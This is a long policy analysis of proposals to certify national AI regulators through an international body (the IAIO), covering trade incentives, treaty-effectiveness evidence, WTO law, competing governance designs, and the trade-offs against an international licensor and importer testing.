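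Under the weak rule, a state that joins gains access to the certified markets, worth 10*s*, and may keep trading with everyone else. Joining is worthwhile when 10*s* is greater than 2, so certified states must account for more than 20 percent of the joining state's trade.

Under the strong rule, the new member must also give up its trade with outsiders, worth 10(1 − *s*). Joining is worthwhile only when 10*s* − 10(1 − *s*) > 2, or 20*s* > 12, so the certified share must exceed 60 percent.

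| Certified share of the state's trade | Net gain from joining, weak rule | Net gain from joining, strong rule |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 5.5 | 3 |
| 60% | 4 | 0 |
| 55% | 3.5 | −1 |
| 20% | 0 | −8 |

Suppose the certified group holds 75 percent and a market worth 20 percentage points leaves, reducing the group to 55 percent. Each remaining member then loses 1 by staying under the strong rule, and the loss grows if others leave. If the group drops the duty to restrict trade in time, membership is worth 3.5 again and the members have a reason to stay. Retreating to the weak rule would then be a sensible way to save the organisation.

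Even if compliance cost nothing, a country would gain from joining under the strong rule only if certified states held more than half of its AI trade. Below that point, it would lose more trade than it gained. A few like-minded founders would therefore probably have to begin with the weak rule and tighten it once they had a majority of the relevant trade. This delay fits the lead time that Trager and colleagues suggest.

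Assuming that every certified state enforces the trade restrictions favors the weak rule. At a certified share of 55 percent, joining is worthwhile only if states holding at least 36 percent of that certified trade shut outsiders out. If fewer do, an outsider can keep most of its customers without a certificate. The weak rule survives a large departure on paper, but the remaining states may not be enforcing the restrictions.

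The model leaves out a great deal:

- It counts no safety benefit from certification, although safety is the purpose of the scheme.
- It treats all trade as equally easy to replace. A country can find another supplier of chatbots more easily than another supplier of advanced chips.
- It gives every state the same *s*. A neighbour that does most of its business with the departing market would want to leave first, even if the group still held 75 percent of world trade.
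- It ignores retaliation, including tariffs on goods that have nothing to do with AI.
- It has no expectations in it. A government may leave at 65 percent because it thinks that others are about to, or stay at 55 percent because it expects the departed market to return.

The biggest difference from the real world is the size of the largest market. The United States has received most of the AI computing capacity added since 2022. Computing capacity isn't the same as trade, but a US exit would plausibly remove far more than 20 points.

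### The evidence from other treaties

Trager and colleagues also rely on a large statistical review of treaties, led by Steven Hoffman and published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022, for the claim that agreements with a trade component are much more likely to achieve their intended effects. The review has some encouraging results for certification, but this claim goes beyond what it tested.

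Hoffman recounts for Democracy Without Borders that his team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties. Only about 82 of these gave enough detail for the team to combine their results, according to an interview with co-author Mathieu Poirier in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*. Those studies covered 53 treaties. The team converted each result to a common statistical scale, then compared treaties in six fields: the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime affairs, security, and trade and finance.

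The review found that only the trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. It found no significant effect in the intended direction for the other five fields. Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* adds that the only design choice that seemed able to improve treaties in those five fields was an enforcement mechanism, meaning a provision for penalties such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Provisions for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference.

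The categories group treaties by subject, rather than by how states enforce them. A trade treaty here means one intended to increase trade, such as the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). The IAIO's purpose would be safety, with trade restrictions as the penalty, so it would belong with the treaties that mostly failed. Poirier also told Nautilus that trade and finance treaties worked whether or not they had enforcement mechanisms. Their success is therefore poor evidence that trade penalties make other agreements work.

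The finding on enforcement is more relevant because it suggests that an IAIO which only audited countries and published the results would achieve little, and that adding a penalty might help. Hoffman's team planned this comparison in advance. The review's protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, lists enforcement mechanisms among the subgroups to examine, which makes it less likely that the researchers tried many comparisons and reported the one that worked. But the review grouped quite different penalties together, so it can't isolate the effect of conditional market access. The poor result for maritime treaties is also a problem for a proposal that uses shipping as one of its models.

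Another finding was that treaties had smaller effects when more countries negotiated them, possibly because negotiators weaken the text until everyone can accept it. Treaties negotiated through economic organisations had measurable effects, while those negotiated through UN agencies did not. Both results favour the small founding group over a UN conference, though the states in small groups may have been more willing to change from the start.

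That last problem affects the whole field, because countries choose which treaties to join and those most willing to comply are often the ones that sign. Chaudoin, Hays and Hicks (2016), in *Do We Really Know the WTO Cures Cancer?*, tested how badly this misleads researchers. They took 94 statistical analyses from 16 published studies of subjects with little or no connection to trade, such as torture, literacy and whether a country has a legislature, and added a variable to each for whether a country belonged to the GATT or the WTO. Membership should have appeared to matter in about one analysis in ten by chance, but it did in about a third. Common statistical corrections didn't remove the false results, and testing membership of a treaty on trade in endangered species produced false results at a similarly high rate.

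Hoffman's review doesn't fully avoid this problem, because combining many studies doesn't remove an error they share. Poirier and Hoffman report that GATT membership was associated with less child labour and easier migration, two of the largest benefits in social and civil liberties. These may be real effects of trade, but Chaudoin and colleagues found results of this kind where they expected no effect. Poirier and Hoffman call for better evidence on when particular treaty designs work. The review gives some support to a regime with penalties over one without them, but it can't establish that the IAIO's penalties would work.

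### Would trade law allow the restrictions?

WTO rules generally forbid members to ban each other's goods or to treat similar goods differently based on which member they come from. A ban on AI from uncertified countries would do both, so the states imposing it would need an exception. Trager and colleagues argue that these states could find one, but note some doubt over whether trade law covers AI at all.

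The GATT, which governs goods, and the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) both allow measures necessary to protect life or health. A state using this exception must not discriminate arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries, or use safety as a pretext for protecting its own industry. To decide whether a measure is necessary, judges consider how important its aim is, how much it contributes to that aim, how much it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available.

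Preventing a public-safety disaster is clearly an important aim. It is harder to show that a ban contributes to that aim, because software is difficult to trace. This difficulty is therefore a legal problem as well as a practical one. If people in Arden can still reach Belmar's model through an app, the ban restricts legitimate trade without doing much for safety. Trager and colleagues think the restrictions would probably pass the test, but only on the demanding condition that they "are effective at mitigating risks".

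An excluded country would also propose that importers instead test each product, wherever it comes from, and admit it if it is safe. Certified states could answer that an importing regulator can't judge a complex AI product without relying on the regulator in its country of origin. That is a good answer for a frontier model whose risks depend on how its developer trained and secured it, but much less convincing for a scanner that uses a small model to read X-rays.

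Both agreements also have security exceptions, and the WTO's agreement on intellectual property has a similar one. Trager and colleagues quote the permissive part, which lets a state take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests. But the GATT limits this to particular circumstances, such as the arms trade, nuclear materials, and war or another emergency in international relations. In 2019 a WTO panel ruled, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia, that judges may check whether such an emergency exists. In 2022 other panels rejected the United States' security defence of its tariffs on steel and aluminium. A shortage of staff at another country's AI regulator probably wouldn't count as an emergency in international relations. Another clause protects measures that states take under the UN Charter to maintain peace. It might apply if the Security Council endorsed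 the scheme, but any permanent member could veto the endorsement.

The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade gives national rules an advantage if they follow international standards, and Trager and colleagues suggest that the IAIO could supply those standards. To do so, the IAIO would have to be open to all WTO members. In 2012 the WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals, refused to treat an agreement on dolphin-safe tuna as a source of international standards because countries could join only by invitation. A club of like-minded founders that chose its own members would have the same problem. The WTO agreement also covers only goods, not AI that companies sell as an online service. Even for goods, it deals with product characteristics and production methods, so it may not cover rules about whether a country has a competent regulator.

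### The shrimp precedent

In the closest case on record, an American law banned shrimp imports from countries that the State Department had not certified. The law was meant to protect endangered sea turtles, which were drowning in shrimp nets. To be certified, most countries had to require the same turtle escape device that American boats used. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), and the United States lost in 1998. The WTO explains in *Understanding the WTO* that the United States lost because it had discriminated between members, not because it was trying to protect the environment. It had offered countries in the western hemisphere, mainly in the Caribbean, technical and financial help that it did not offer the four complainants.

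Howse (2002) argues that the ruling left certification of whole countries intact. The judges objected to how the United States applied its law. It had negotiated seriously with some exporters but not others, and it had demanded essentially its own programme whatever the local conditions. After the United States agreed to certify any country with a comparably effective programme, it won the follow-up case in 2001 without having to accept weaker protection for turtles.

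This precedent broadly favours the IAIO, because states could choose their own institutions as long as they met the standard, and an outside body, rather than a rival government, would judge them. It also suggests that the founders would have to offer comparable negotiations and assistance to countries they dislike, and that the certifier would need to accept different arrangements that work equally well. The American law automatically certified countries whose waters had no relevant turtles, and Howse suggests that applying the law where fishing posed no danger to turtles might have been disproportionate. By the same reasoning, the IAIO would be wise to certify countries with no frontier developers or large data centres without a full audit.

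The original American ban kept out shrimp from uncertified countries even when the crew had used the turtle-safe device, and the judges counted this against it. Jurisdictional certification would likewise shut out a careful AI company in a badly regulated country. By 2001 the United States was admitting turtle-safe shipments from uncertified countries. Howse argues that it didn't have to, because the judges had reaffirmed that states may make market access depend on another government's policies. His reading is plausible, but the judges never had to rule on a scheme that accepted comparable programmes and still shut out turtle-safe shipments from uncertified countries. Certified states could reduce the legal risk by admitting companies that submit to direct inspection, but those companies' governments would then feel less pressure to fix their regulators.

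The United States also had an easier test to meet in the shrimp case because it relied on an exception for conserving natural resources, which requires only that a measure relate to that goal. Howse notes that the exception for life and health, the one most likely to fit AI safety, requires the measure to be necessary.

States could avoid much of this argument by getting a waiver from WTO members. The Kimberley Process has one, and the EU cites it as a justification for its diamond restrictions in the database entry *European Union #229 (v.4)*. But members normally grant waivers by consensus, and an AI scheme aimed partly at large uncertified states probably could not rely on those states to consent.

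In practice, certified states may have little to fear from a WTO ruling. The United States has blocked appointments to the Appellate Body, which has had too few members to hear appeals since December 2019. A state that loses before a panel can still file an appeal, which leaves the ruling without binding force, as the United States did after losing the steel and aluminium cases. The EU, China, Japan, Britain and some other members have agreed to arbitrate appeals among themselves, so a dispute between the EU and China could still end in a binding decision, but one between the United States and China could do so only if both accepted the panel's report.

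The same weakness would leave certified states exposed to retaliation. If Belmar had a powerful ally, that ally could answer the AI restrictions with tariffs on cars or farm products, and the certified states would have no reliable court in which to challenge the tariffs. Such retaliation would raise the cost of staying certified, which was only 2 in the example above.

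## Which versions of the idea have been published?

At least four published designs would have outsiders judge how well a country regulates AI. The 2023 proposal by Trager and colleagues is the most detailed and has the most developed trade penalty for countries that fail. Other proposals also use words such as audit, standard and certificate, but apply them to models, companies or testing institutes.

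### An earlier IAIO

The initials IAIO predate the idea of certifying countries. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Erdélyi and Goldsmith, 2020) proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Organization, a forum where governments, companies and academics would discuss AI policy and write recommendations, guidelines and standards. States would not have had to follow these, at least at first, so there were no binding requirements to certify countries against.

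Erdélyi, a legal scholar, and Goldsmith, a computer scientist, thought that a forum would not be enough in the long run and that an organisation would have to make and enforce binding rules. Many countries lack the technical skill to detect violations, one country's AI policy affects its neighbours, and governments have a reason to cheat when AI changes their relative power. They recommended an informal start because, in 2020, governments were unlikely to hand over decisions about a technology with military uses, and nobody could predict what the rules would need to cover. Their example was the GATT, which began as a loose arrangement and grew into the WTO.

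How binding an arrangement is can be judged by how precise its rules are, whether states have a legal duty to follow them, and whether a third party can interpret and enforce them. The IAIO proposed in 2023 is an unusual mixture because it has fairly precise standards and auditors to judge compliance, but relies on the threat of losing trade instead of a legal duty.

Erdélyi and Goldsmith argue that when powerful states force rules on weaker ones, the rules lose their legitimacy, and people inside the weaker state block their implementation. Belmar's parliament, for example, might copy the licensing rules to protect its exports while its ministry quietly ignored them. The IAIO's auditors should notice this, but they can't make the ministry willing to enforce the rules. Still, the argument is probably too pessimistic. Once a regulator exists, its staff and the companies that have paid to comply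 may defend it, whatever the motive for creating it.

By May 2020 the two authors also doubted that the world needed a new organisation. The OECD had opened an AI policy observatory, UNESCO was drafting ethical standards, and France and Canada were launching a partnership on AI. Any of these might grow into the forum they wanted, and adding another organisation could be counterproductive. This is a good argument against a second forum, but a weaker one against a certifier, which needs inspectors and the right to see a regulator's files.

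### Judging the regulator

The Advanced AI Governance Organization that Ho and colleagues described in July 2023 is closer to the later IAIO, although they left its powers open. It would set standards and help states apply them. It might also monitor compliance, which could be done in several ways. States could report on themselves, as they do under the Paris Agreement on climate change. The organisation could check each country's regulations and sometimes their enforcement, as ICAO, the IMO and FATF do. Or it could find and inspect large data centres itself. The second option is effectively jurisdictional certification, though Ho and colleagues don't use that term. The third is closer to direct international oversight of developers. They expect more intrusive monitoring to be harder for states to agree on.

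They also suggest that states that take part might be rewarded with computing power, or with access to advanced AI from an international public-private partnership. These rewards could matter more to Belmar than the threat of a trade ban, since Belmar has little AI to export and can't build a frontier model. They would matter less to Arden, whose own companies already make such models. A scheme that relied on rewards alone would therefore have the least influence over the countries where the most dangerous development takes place.

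*The Forum on AI Risk and Resilience (FAIRR)*, from the American think tank Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), proposes a forum where countries would agree on rules that are not legally binding. Each country's regulators would put the rules into practice, and members would then review each other's regulators, as FATF members do. SCSP expects companies to leave a country that did badly, and investors to hold back, because they would see it as a higher risk. Governments would not have to restrict trade with that country.

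It is unclear why investors would react that way. An investor in an AI company cares about a foreign regulator's failings if they are likely to cost the company money. If no government penalises the country, weak rules might save the company money, at least until an accident happens. Peer review also has the familiar weakness that a country has some reason to be lenient when it examines others this year if it expects to be examined next year.

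SCSP's voting system is more specific and stranger than anything in the 2023 proposal. The forum would start with the G20 and add any state that is home to a developer above some compute threshold. Those developers would also be full voting members. States together would have twice as many votes as companies. Each state would get at least one vote, and its share would depend on how many qualifying companies it hosts.

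Suppose twenty states join and eight companies qualify, four in Arden and four in one other country. If all companies have equal votes, Arden's four would hold about 17 percent of the vote, while Arden's government, which regulates them, would hold about 10 percent. The two leading governments and the eight companies would together hold 54 percent, enough to outvote the other eighteen states if a simple majority decides. Governments as a group would remain dominant, as SCSP wants, but companies would vote on the standards their own regulators must enforce. Under the 2023 proposal, companies only help to draft those standards. SCSP also specifies who pays, which Trager and colleagues leave open. States would cover most of the budget in proportion to their votes, and companies would pay the rest according to their market value.

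Proposals modelled on FATF differ in what they take from it, and may leave out its penalty for failing countries. Shankar's *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model for the G7* recommends FATF as a model to the governments behind the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Shankar admires how FATF grew from a G7 project into a body of 40 members, including China, and encouraged countries to set up specialised units against financial crime. National AI safety institutes could play a similar part to those units. But Shankar does not think FATF's lists of failing countries would transfer easily to AI. Governments might cut a risky country off from advanced models or cloud computing, but the G7 would first have to agree much more closely on AI policy and data protection.

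### What Chinese and Western scientists agreed on

In September 2024, Chinese and Western scientists endorsed several parts of jurisdictional certification, without using the term, at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings on the dangers of advanced AI. Their *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) calls for an international body to bring national AI safety authorities together and ensure that states adopt and implement a minimum set of measures, including model registration, disclosure, and tripwires (warning signs that trigger a response). The body could later set standards for checking how each country implements its safety rules. States could back these standards with penalties, such as making access to markets depend on compliance.

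This shows that support for the idea extends beyond Western governance researchers. However, the scientists were not negotiating for their governments, so Beijing and Washington might not accept the idea.

The statement's wording also allows quite different schemes. The body would foster "dialogue and collaboration in the development and auditing of AI safety regulations", which could mean that its own staff audit each country or that national authorities audit each other with its help. The statement also doesn't specify whether a whole country would lose market access, as it would under the 2023 proposal, or only the developer at fault.

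IDAIS also differs on what national regulators should demand. A developer whose model passed certain capability thresholds would have to give its regulator a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe enough to deploy. This would avoid the ageing compute threshold in the 2023 sample standard, but it would make the certifier's work harder. Its auditor would have to understand a long technical argument to check whether Arden's agency was right to accept it, which is harder than checking whether the agency verified the hardware for a training run.

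The statement also calls on states to work towards mutual recognition, in which each country accepts the others' safety frameworks even where the details differ. Arden could then accept Belmar's approval of a model instead of repeating the work. Two governments can arrange this between themselves, so mutual recognition doesn't strictly require an international certifier. But this becomes cumbersome as more countries join, since twenty countries would need 190 pairwise agreements, while a single certifier would need to audit twenty regulators. A certifier could also give governments a common basis for recognising one another, which is probably the most natural way to combine certification with mutual recognition.

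The IDAIS signatories see this body as a first step, whereas Trager and colleagues describe a system that could last. In the longer term, the signatories want states to go further and create an international regime that prevents anyone from developing models that could cause a global catastrophe.

### A treaty that audits models

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed earlier proposals and then put forward their own, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. It works as follows:

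1. National AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, set a compute threshold.
2. During the training of any model above it, the institutes or other public bodies test the model, with at least partial access to its inner workings.
3. Accredited private firms audit the developer's security and its management of risk.
4. If the institutes find that the model poses an unacceptable risk, the states that signed the treaty ensure that development pauses.

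Cloud providers would have to identify their customers and report how much computing power they use. States would also track chips and allow inspections, perhaps by an international body.

The treaty differs from jurisdictional certification at the second step, where the auditors examine a model and its developer instead of the country's regulator. If one of Arden's four frontier developers builds a dangerous model, that developer has to stop and the other three can carry on. Under the IAIO, Arden would lose its certificate if its agency failed to deal with dangerous models, but not just because a developer built one.

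The treaty deals with the danger more directly, but its tests aren't enough on their own. Scholefield and colleagues cite a warning from Britain's institute that the institute's tests can't certify a system as safe, and they add audits of security and management. National regulators under the IAIO would face the same difficulty.

The institutes would also have to trust each other's test results. Some tests need security clearance and deep access to a model, so an institute may be able to run them only on models from its own country. If Belmar's institute passed a local model after a careless test, Arden would have little way of knowing. The treaty's inspections and chip tracking would help show whether a developer had hidden a training run, but not whether an institute had tested a declared model competently. An outside audit of the institutes would address that, so the treaty might need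 something like a certifier after all.

The two plans differ in other ways. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models. Scholefield and colleagues say it needs both the United States and China to be effective, so it could not begin with a few willing states and hope to draw in the rest. They consider sharing AI's benefits and trade the two most promising incentives for signing, but the treaty provisions they list do not include a trade penalty.

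### Starting with a club

A club of aligned states could use the IAIO's procedure unchanged, so the two proposals differ mainly in which states go first. Trager and colleagues give a tactical reason for preparing such a group while broader negotiations continue. If a few states can credibly go ahead alone, the others may find it harder to block an agreement by refusing to sign.

Ho and colleagues add that urgent dangers may leave no time for a larger group, but warn that a club may find it harder to enlist other countries later. SCSP shares this concern and so wants China in its forum from the beginning, partly to keep it from organising other countries around competing rules.

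The admission rule matters more than the number of founders. Five founding states can run a genuine certification scheme if any country can apply and the auditors judge only its regulator. But if existing members can reject Belmar because they dislike its foreign policy, people can't learn much about its regulator from its lack of a certificate. Belmar's government would also have little reason to improve the regulator if it expected to be rejected anyway.

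### Doing without a central certifier

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, sees no present path to global governance of advanced AI, because the United States and China are rivals over technical standards and much else, and because policing how every country uses AI might require worldwide surveillance. Ball would start with domestic law. A government commission would license several competing private bodies, and developers could choose to be certified by one of them. That body would audit the developer once a year. In return, the developer could not be sued under tort law when customers misused its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

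This plan's penalty for negligent oversight closely resembles that of jurisdictional certification. If the commission finds that a private body has been negligent, it can revoke that body's licence, and every developer the body certified loses its legal protection. Careful developers suffer along with careless ones, as they would if their country lost its certificate, so companies have a reason to want a competent overseer. Under Ball's plan, they can also switch to a better one, while under Arden's they would have to lobby their government or move abroad.

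Ball argues that private bodies can work across borders more easily than governments can, and that domestic arrangements that work would be easy to export if other countries wanted them. This is plausible for the technical work, because one firm of auditors could apply the same tests in many countries. The reward for developers, protection from lawsuits in American courts, would be harder to export. It would do little for a developer facing a claim in Belmar, so Belmar would have to change its own law. Belmar might also license lenient private bodies to attract developers. Ball's commission could prevent that in the United States but would have no authority over bodies licensed in Belmar. An international certifier is meant to fill that gap.

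In October 2026, Komaitis (2026) argued against a central institution in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, a response to a Finnish-Norwegian call that raised the possibility of a new international body for frontier AI. Komaitis supports mandatory testing and independent evaluation, but worries that too few institutions can examine frontier models for themselves. Governments may end up relying on AI companies for the evidence they need to regulate those same companies. He proposes building expertise in many countries and connecting it.

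Komaitis wants AI evaluation institutes to work like the organisations that maintain the internet, with common methods that make a result from London comparable with one from Nairobi. Institutes would seek accreditation to show that they could handle frontier systems competently and securely. On the internet, separate organisations look after technical standards, numerical addresses and domain names, and none of them runs the whole network. Internet security developed in a similar way. After a malicious program, the Morris worm, disrupted much of the internet in 1988, response teams formed around different networks and countries, and from 1990 an international forum helped them share what they learned.

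Komaitis concedes that AI is far more concentrated than the internet, which weakens the comparison. A response team can examine an attack on its own network without anyone's permission, but an institute in Nairobi can examine the inside of a closed American model only if the developer agrees or the American government compels it to. The network would therefore depend heavily on the few governments that have jurisdiction over frontier developers, and these are the governments whose oversight most needs an outside check.

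### Which differences are real

| Design | What is under examination | Who examines it | How binding the standards are | What follows from failure | Who can join |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdélyi and Goldsmith | nothing; the body writes standards | nobody | voluntary at first | no penalty | governments, companies and academics |
| Trager and colleagues | a country's laws and regulator | the IAIO | a condition of certification | loss of trade with certified states | states, perhaps a few at first |
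| Ho and colleagues | possibly a country's rules and enforcement | the new organisation, perhaps with industry | left open | possibly loss of trade or of access to AI | left open |
| SCSP | national regulators | other members | not legally binding | companies and investors withdraw | G20 states, other states with large developers, and the developers |
| IDAIS | a country's safety rules | the new body or national authorities | a required minimum | penalties, such as loss of market access | states, through their safety authorities |
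| Scholefield and colleagues | models and developers | national institutes and private auditors | binding by treaty | development pauses | states, including the US and China |
| Club of aligned states | whatever the members choose | the members or their certifier | set by the members | exclusion from the club's benefits | states the members accept |
| Ball | developers and their private overseers | private bodies and a government commission | voluntary | loss of legal protection | developers that opt in |
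| Komaitis | models and testing institutes | a network of institutes | common technical standards | depends on national governments | institutes in any country |

The categories and names given to these proposals don't reliably show how they differ. Maas (2024), in *Crafting International Institutions for Advanced AI*, sorts proposed institutions by function. He places the 2023 IAIO among the bodies that coordinate national policies, and the organisation described by Ho and colleagues among those that enforce restrictions, as the IAEA does. Yet both might audit countries and could use trade restrictions, and both borrow from ICAO and FATF. They would differ greatly only if states chose the most intrusive powers on Ho's list. Maas also lists a French proposal for a "World AI Organisation" as a place for states to reach political agreement, which makes it more like the 2020 IAIO than the 2023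 one.

"Global overseer" would be another misleading label for the IAIO, and fits a supranational licensor better. But Komaitis does disagree with Trager and colleagues about countries like Belmar. They would let Belmar hand its monitoring to the IAIO indefinitely, whereas he wants each country to have enough expertise of its own to judge how AI will affect its people.

The choice between examining models and examining regulators has larger consequences. A test provides evidence about one model, so each new model needs its own test. A country's certificate also covers models that its companies haven't built yet, because it rests on a prediction that the regulator will handle them properly. Relying on certificates is therefore less work for other countries, but a mistaken certificate could let through many dangerous models before the next audit.

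Some of these designs could work together. A certified country might use Ball's private bodies to oversee its developers, with the IAIO auditing the commission that licenses those bodies. It could also send difficult models to Komaitis's network for testing. But Ball's system is voluntary, and the sample standard in the 2023 proposal requires a licence for every frontier model. To be certified under that standard, the country would have to make oversight compulsory for frontier developers, removing the choice Ball wants to give them.

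## What does it gain over an international licensor?

Under jurisdictional certification, Arden's four frontier developers ask Arden's own agency for permission to train a large model, rather than asking an international office as they would under a supranational licensor. Supporters can claim that this arrangement respects sovereignty, copes better with growth, protects trade secrets and allows faster action, though some of these claims are stronger than others.

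### Who decides, and who wrote the rules

The United Nations University considers a single global AI regulator unlikely, because AI is so important to geopolitics that governments will keep sovereignty central to its regulation. Governments would give up less sovereignty to a certifier than to a licensor. Under certification, Arden's parliament writes the law and Arden's officials decide each application.

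In principle, states could also choose how to meet the standard, but the three licences that Trager and colleagues sketch leave them little choice. A country that preferred to rely on compulsory insurance and heavy damages could not get a certificate, however well its system worked. The founders could instead base the standard on results, but auditors would then need more judgement to apply it. Either way, each country would still make its own decision on each model. Governments with frontier developers probably value that more than the freedom to choose how to meet the standard.

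Countries outside the founding group get a worse deal. Belmar would have to choose between accepting rules it had no part in writing and losing its customers. Deasey-Weinstein argues in *When the framework doesn't fit* that rules modelled on the EU AI Act exceed the regulatory capacity of many smaller countries. A standard drafted by Arden's experts could likewise demand more than Belmar's regulator can manage.

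Board seats for countries without advanced AI would help a little. Governments of large markets already regulate foreign developers, as the EU AI Act does for those who sell in Europe, so the alternative for Belmar may be several foreign rulebooks on which it has no vote. A licensor would also need some way to make outsiders submit, most obviously trade restrictions. The complaint is fair, but it gives Belmar no reason to prefer a licensor.

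One option in the 2023 proposal would remove much of the advantage. Certified states could make trade depend on whether a country's firms accept monitoring by the IAIO or by a leading state. A foreign inspector who could close off export markets would look much like a licensor to a company in Belmar. Trager and colleagues concede that this option would be controversial and might make certification itself less desirable.

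### Counting audits and tests

A certifier's workload depends mainly on the number of regulators, and a licensor's on the number of models. If the IAIO audited each of the roughly 190 states every two years, it would carry out about 95 audits a year. Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which appeared between March 2023 and mid-2025, or about fifteen a year. At those rates, testing frontier models would be simpler.

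That count overstates the certifier's workload, because most states have no frontier developer or large data centre and would need only a brief check. If twenty states needed a full audit, the IAIO would carry out ten a year, compared with the licensor's fifteen tests. An audit of a whole agency could easily cost more than a test of one model. Neither workload is large for an international organisation, so scale gives little reason to prefer certification if the standards cover only the frontier as it stood in 2025.

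The argument is stronger if the number of capable developers grows, which seems likely. Kumar and Manning forecast 103 to 306 models above the same threshold by the end of 2028, which implies 20 to 78 new ones a year. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, noted in November 2025 that a growing number of Chinese companies were developing models. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $1 million in four years, and many more companies could afford it.

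A certifier can cope with this growth by sampling. Suppose Arden's agency mishandles one licence application in ten, and the auditors pick twenty applications at random. They have a nearly 90 percent chance of picking at least one that the agency mishandled, whether it processed 200 applications or 2,000. A licensor can't sample, because every applicant needs an answer. If the standards were extended to ordinary AI, such as software that reads X-rays or sorts job applications, a licensor would have to review thousands of products.

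However, certification only moves the work to national regulators, each of which needs people who understand AI, while a licensor could concentrate its experts in one place. And whenever a country hands its monitoring to the IAIO, the international staff have to examine firms themselves. Certification therefore scales well for the international body, but it puts more strain on the world's supply of AI experts.

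### Letting importers test the models

Importing states could also test foreign models themselves, without either kind of international body. The United States already does some of this. In April 2026, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, and estimated that its capabilities were about eight months behind the frontier. The model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download it, so the testers didn't need a Chinese regulator's help.

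A closed model is harder to test because the testers need the developer's cooperation, which a country with a large market could demand as a condition of sale. But testers can't tell from the finished model whether the developer protects the weights from theft or has a more dangerous model it hasn't released. The evidence on capabilities can also be thin. CAISI had to estimate the overall cyber capability of the Chinese model Kimi K3 from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, and reported a wider margin of error than for the other models.

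Separate testing also multiplies the work. If twenty importing states each tested fifteen models a year, they would run 300 tests, and every developer would have to satisfy twenty governments. The United Nations University points out that large multinationals can afford lawyers for dozens of regulatory regimes, while smaller companies often can't.

States could save effort by accepting one another's results, if they trusted them. In 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. In the announcement from NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted" and that his department would ensure continued American leadership. The measurements may be sound, but a Chinese developer could reasonably doubt that the same department would welcome a Chinese model that threatened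 American sales.

Direct testing is nevertheless a serious alternative to certification for a small number of very capable models. One country can begin testing alone, and it learns about the model itself instead of a foreign agency's practices. But testing doesn't let the country oversee the months in which a company trains the model and stores the weights.

### Keeping secrets from the inspectors

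A licensor's staff would need to know a great deal about how the leading companies build their models. Trager and colleagues worry that such staff could learn algorithms, ways of preparing data or key training settings, and pass them on. Spies could also copy the files that the body stored. Trager and colleagues cite research on an earlier belief that states used the IAEA to discover technological secrets. The IAEA's statute forbids its staff to disclose industrial secrets, but inspectors still remember what they saw after they go home.

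Under jurisdictional certification, national regulators would limit how widely developers' secrets are shared. Arden's agency would see the secrets of Arden's developers and pass on only what the IAIO needed. A leak from that agency would expose Arden's companies, whereas a leak from an international licensor could expose every country's companies.

The firewall has a gap at the audit. When auditors ask Arden's agency for its records on twenty training runs, they see descriptions of the training procedure and the data, because the sample standard requires developers to file both. The agency could black out the sensitive passages, but then it could also black out evidence of its own mistakes. The auditors could instead read the files in the agency's offices and take no copies, which would protect the files, but they would still learn the ideas in them.

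Trager and colleagues think the main remaining danger lies in how the standards are written. Suppose a developer in Arden discovers how to train equally capable models with a tenth of the compute. A model that used to require 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP now requires 2 × 10²³, so it no longer needs a licence under the sample threshold. The IAIO should lower the threshold, but it can do so promptly only if it knows about the discovery, which Arden has a strong incentive to hide.

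The IAIO might not need the full secret. A regulator that knows how much compute each model used and how well it performed can estimate the gain in efficiency without learning the method. That wouldn't remove the problem, because just knowing that a tenfold saving is possible would encourage rivals to look for it. Other standards need more detail. To guard against people adding dangerous capabilities to a released model, the drafters have to know how people might do it. But a test for bias, or for whether a model will give instructions for terrorism, may require few secrets or none.

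For the harder cases, Trager and colleagues borrow from the IAEA's handling of intelligence. After Iraq's clandestine nuclear sites came to light following the 1991 Gulf War, the agency decided to consider material from national intelligence services, while keeping its own ability to check it. To reassure those services, the agency had staff sign nondisclosure agreements, showed the material to only a few people, punished breaches and tightened its physical and computer security. Governments could also brief the director general in private.

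Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, examined whether protections of this kind worked, using new data on disclosures to the IAEA and every known case of nuclear proliferation. They concluded that stronger protection led states to share more intelligence and led to fewer suspected nuclear facilities. Carnegie later co-wrote the IAIO proposal. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, also judged that intelligence sharing is critical to verifying arms control agreements, despite the risks to intelligence services and inspectors.

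The IAEA precedent is encouraging, but it covers a different kind of secret. A government that tells the IAEA about a rival's hidden reactor risks exposing its sources, but it may see the rival punished. If it explains its own company's training method, it gives away a commercial lead in return for a better-chosen threshold. The IAEA's procedures would be much better suited to handling intelligence from Arden about an unlicensed training run abroad. Trager and colleagues accept that leading states will probably withhold some information even where sharing it would serve the public.

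They also suggest that a state could recommend a standard without giving the technical reason, though they admit that such advice may be less persuasive. It could also be self-serving. Carnegie and Carson warn that confidential sharing gives well-informed states a subtle form of influence and conflicts with the ideal of transparency. If Arden urged the IAIO to require a security feature that only Arden's companies had, the IAIO's staff would struggle to tell a genuine warning from protectionism.

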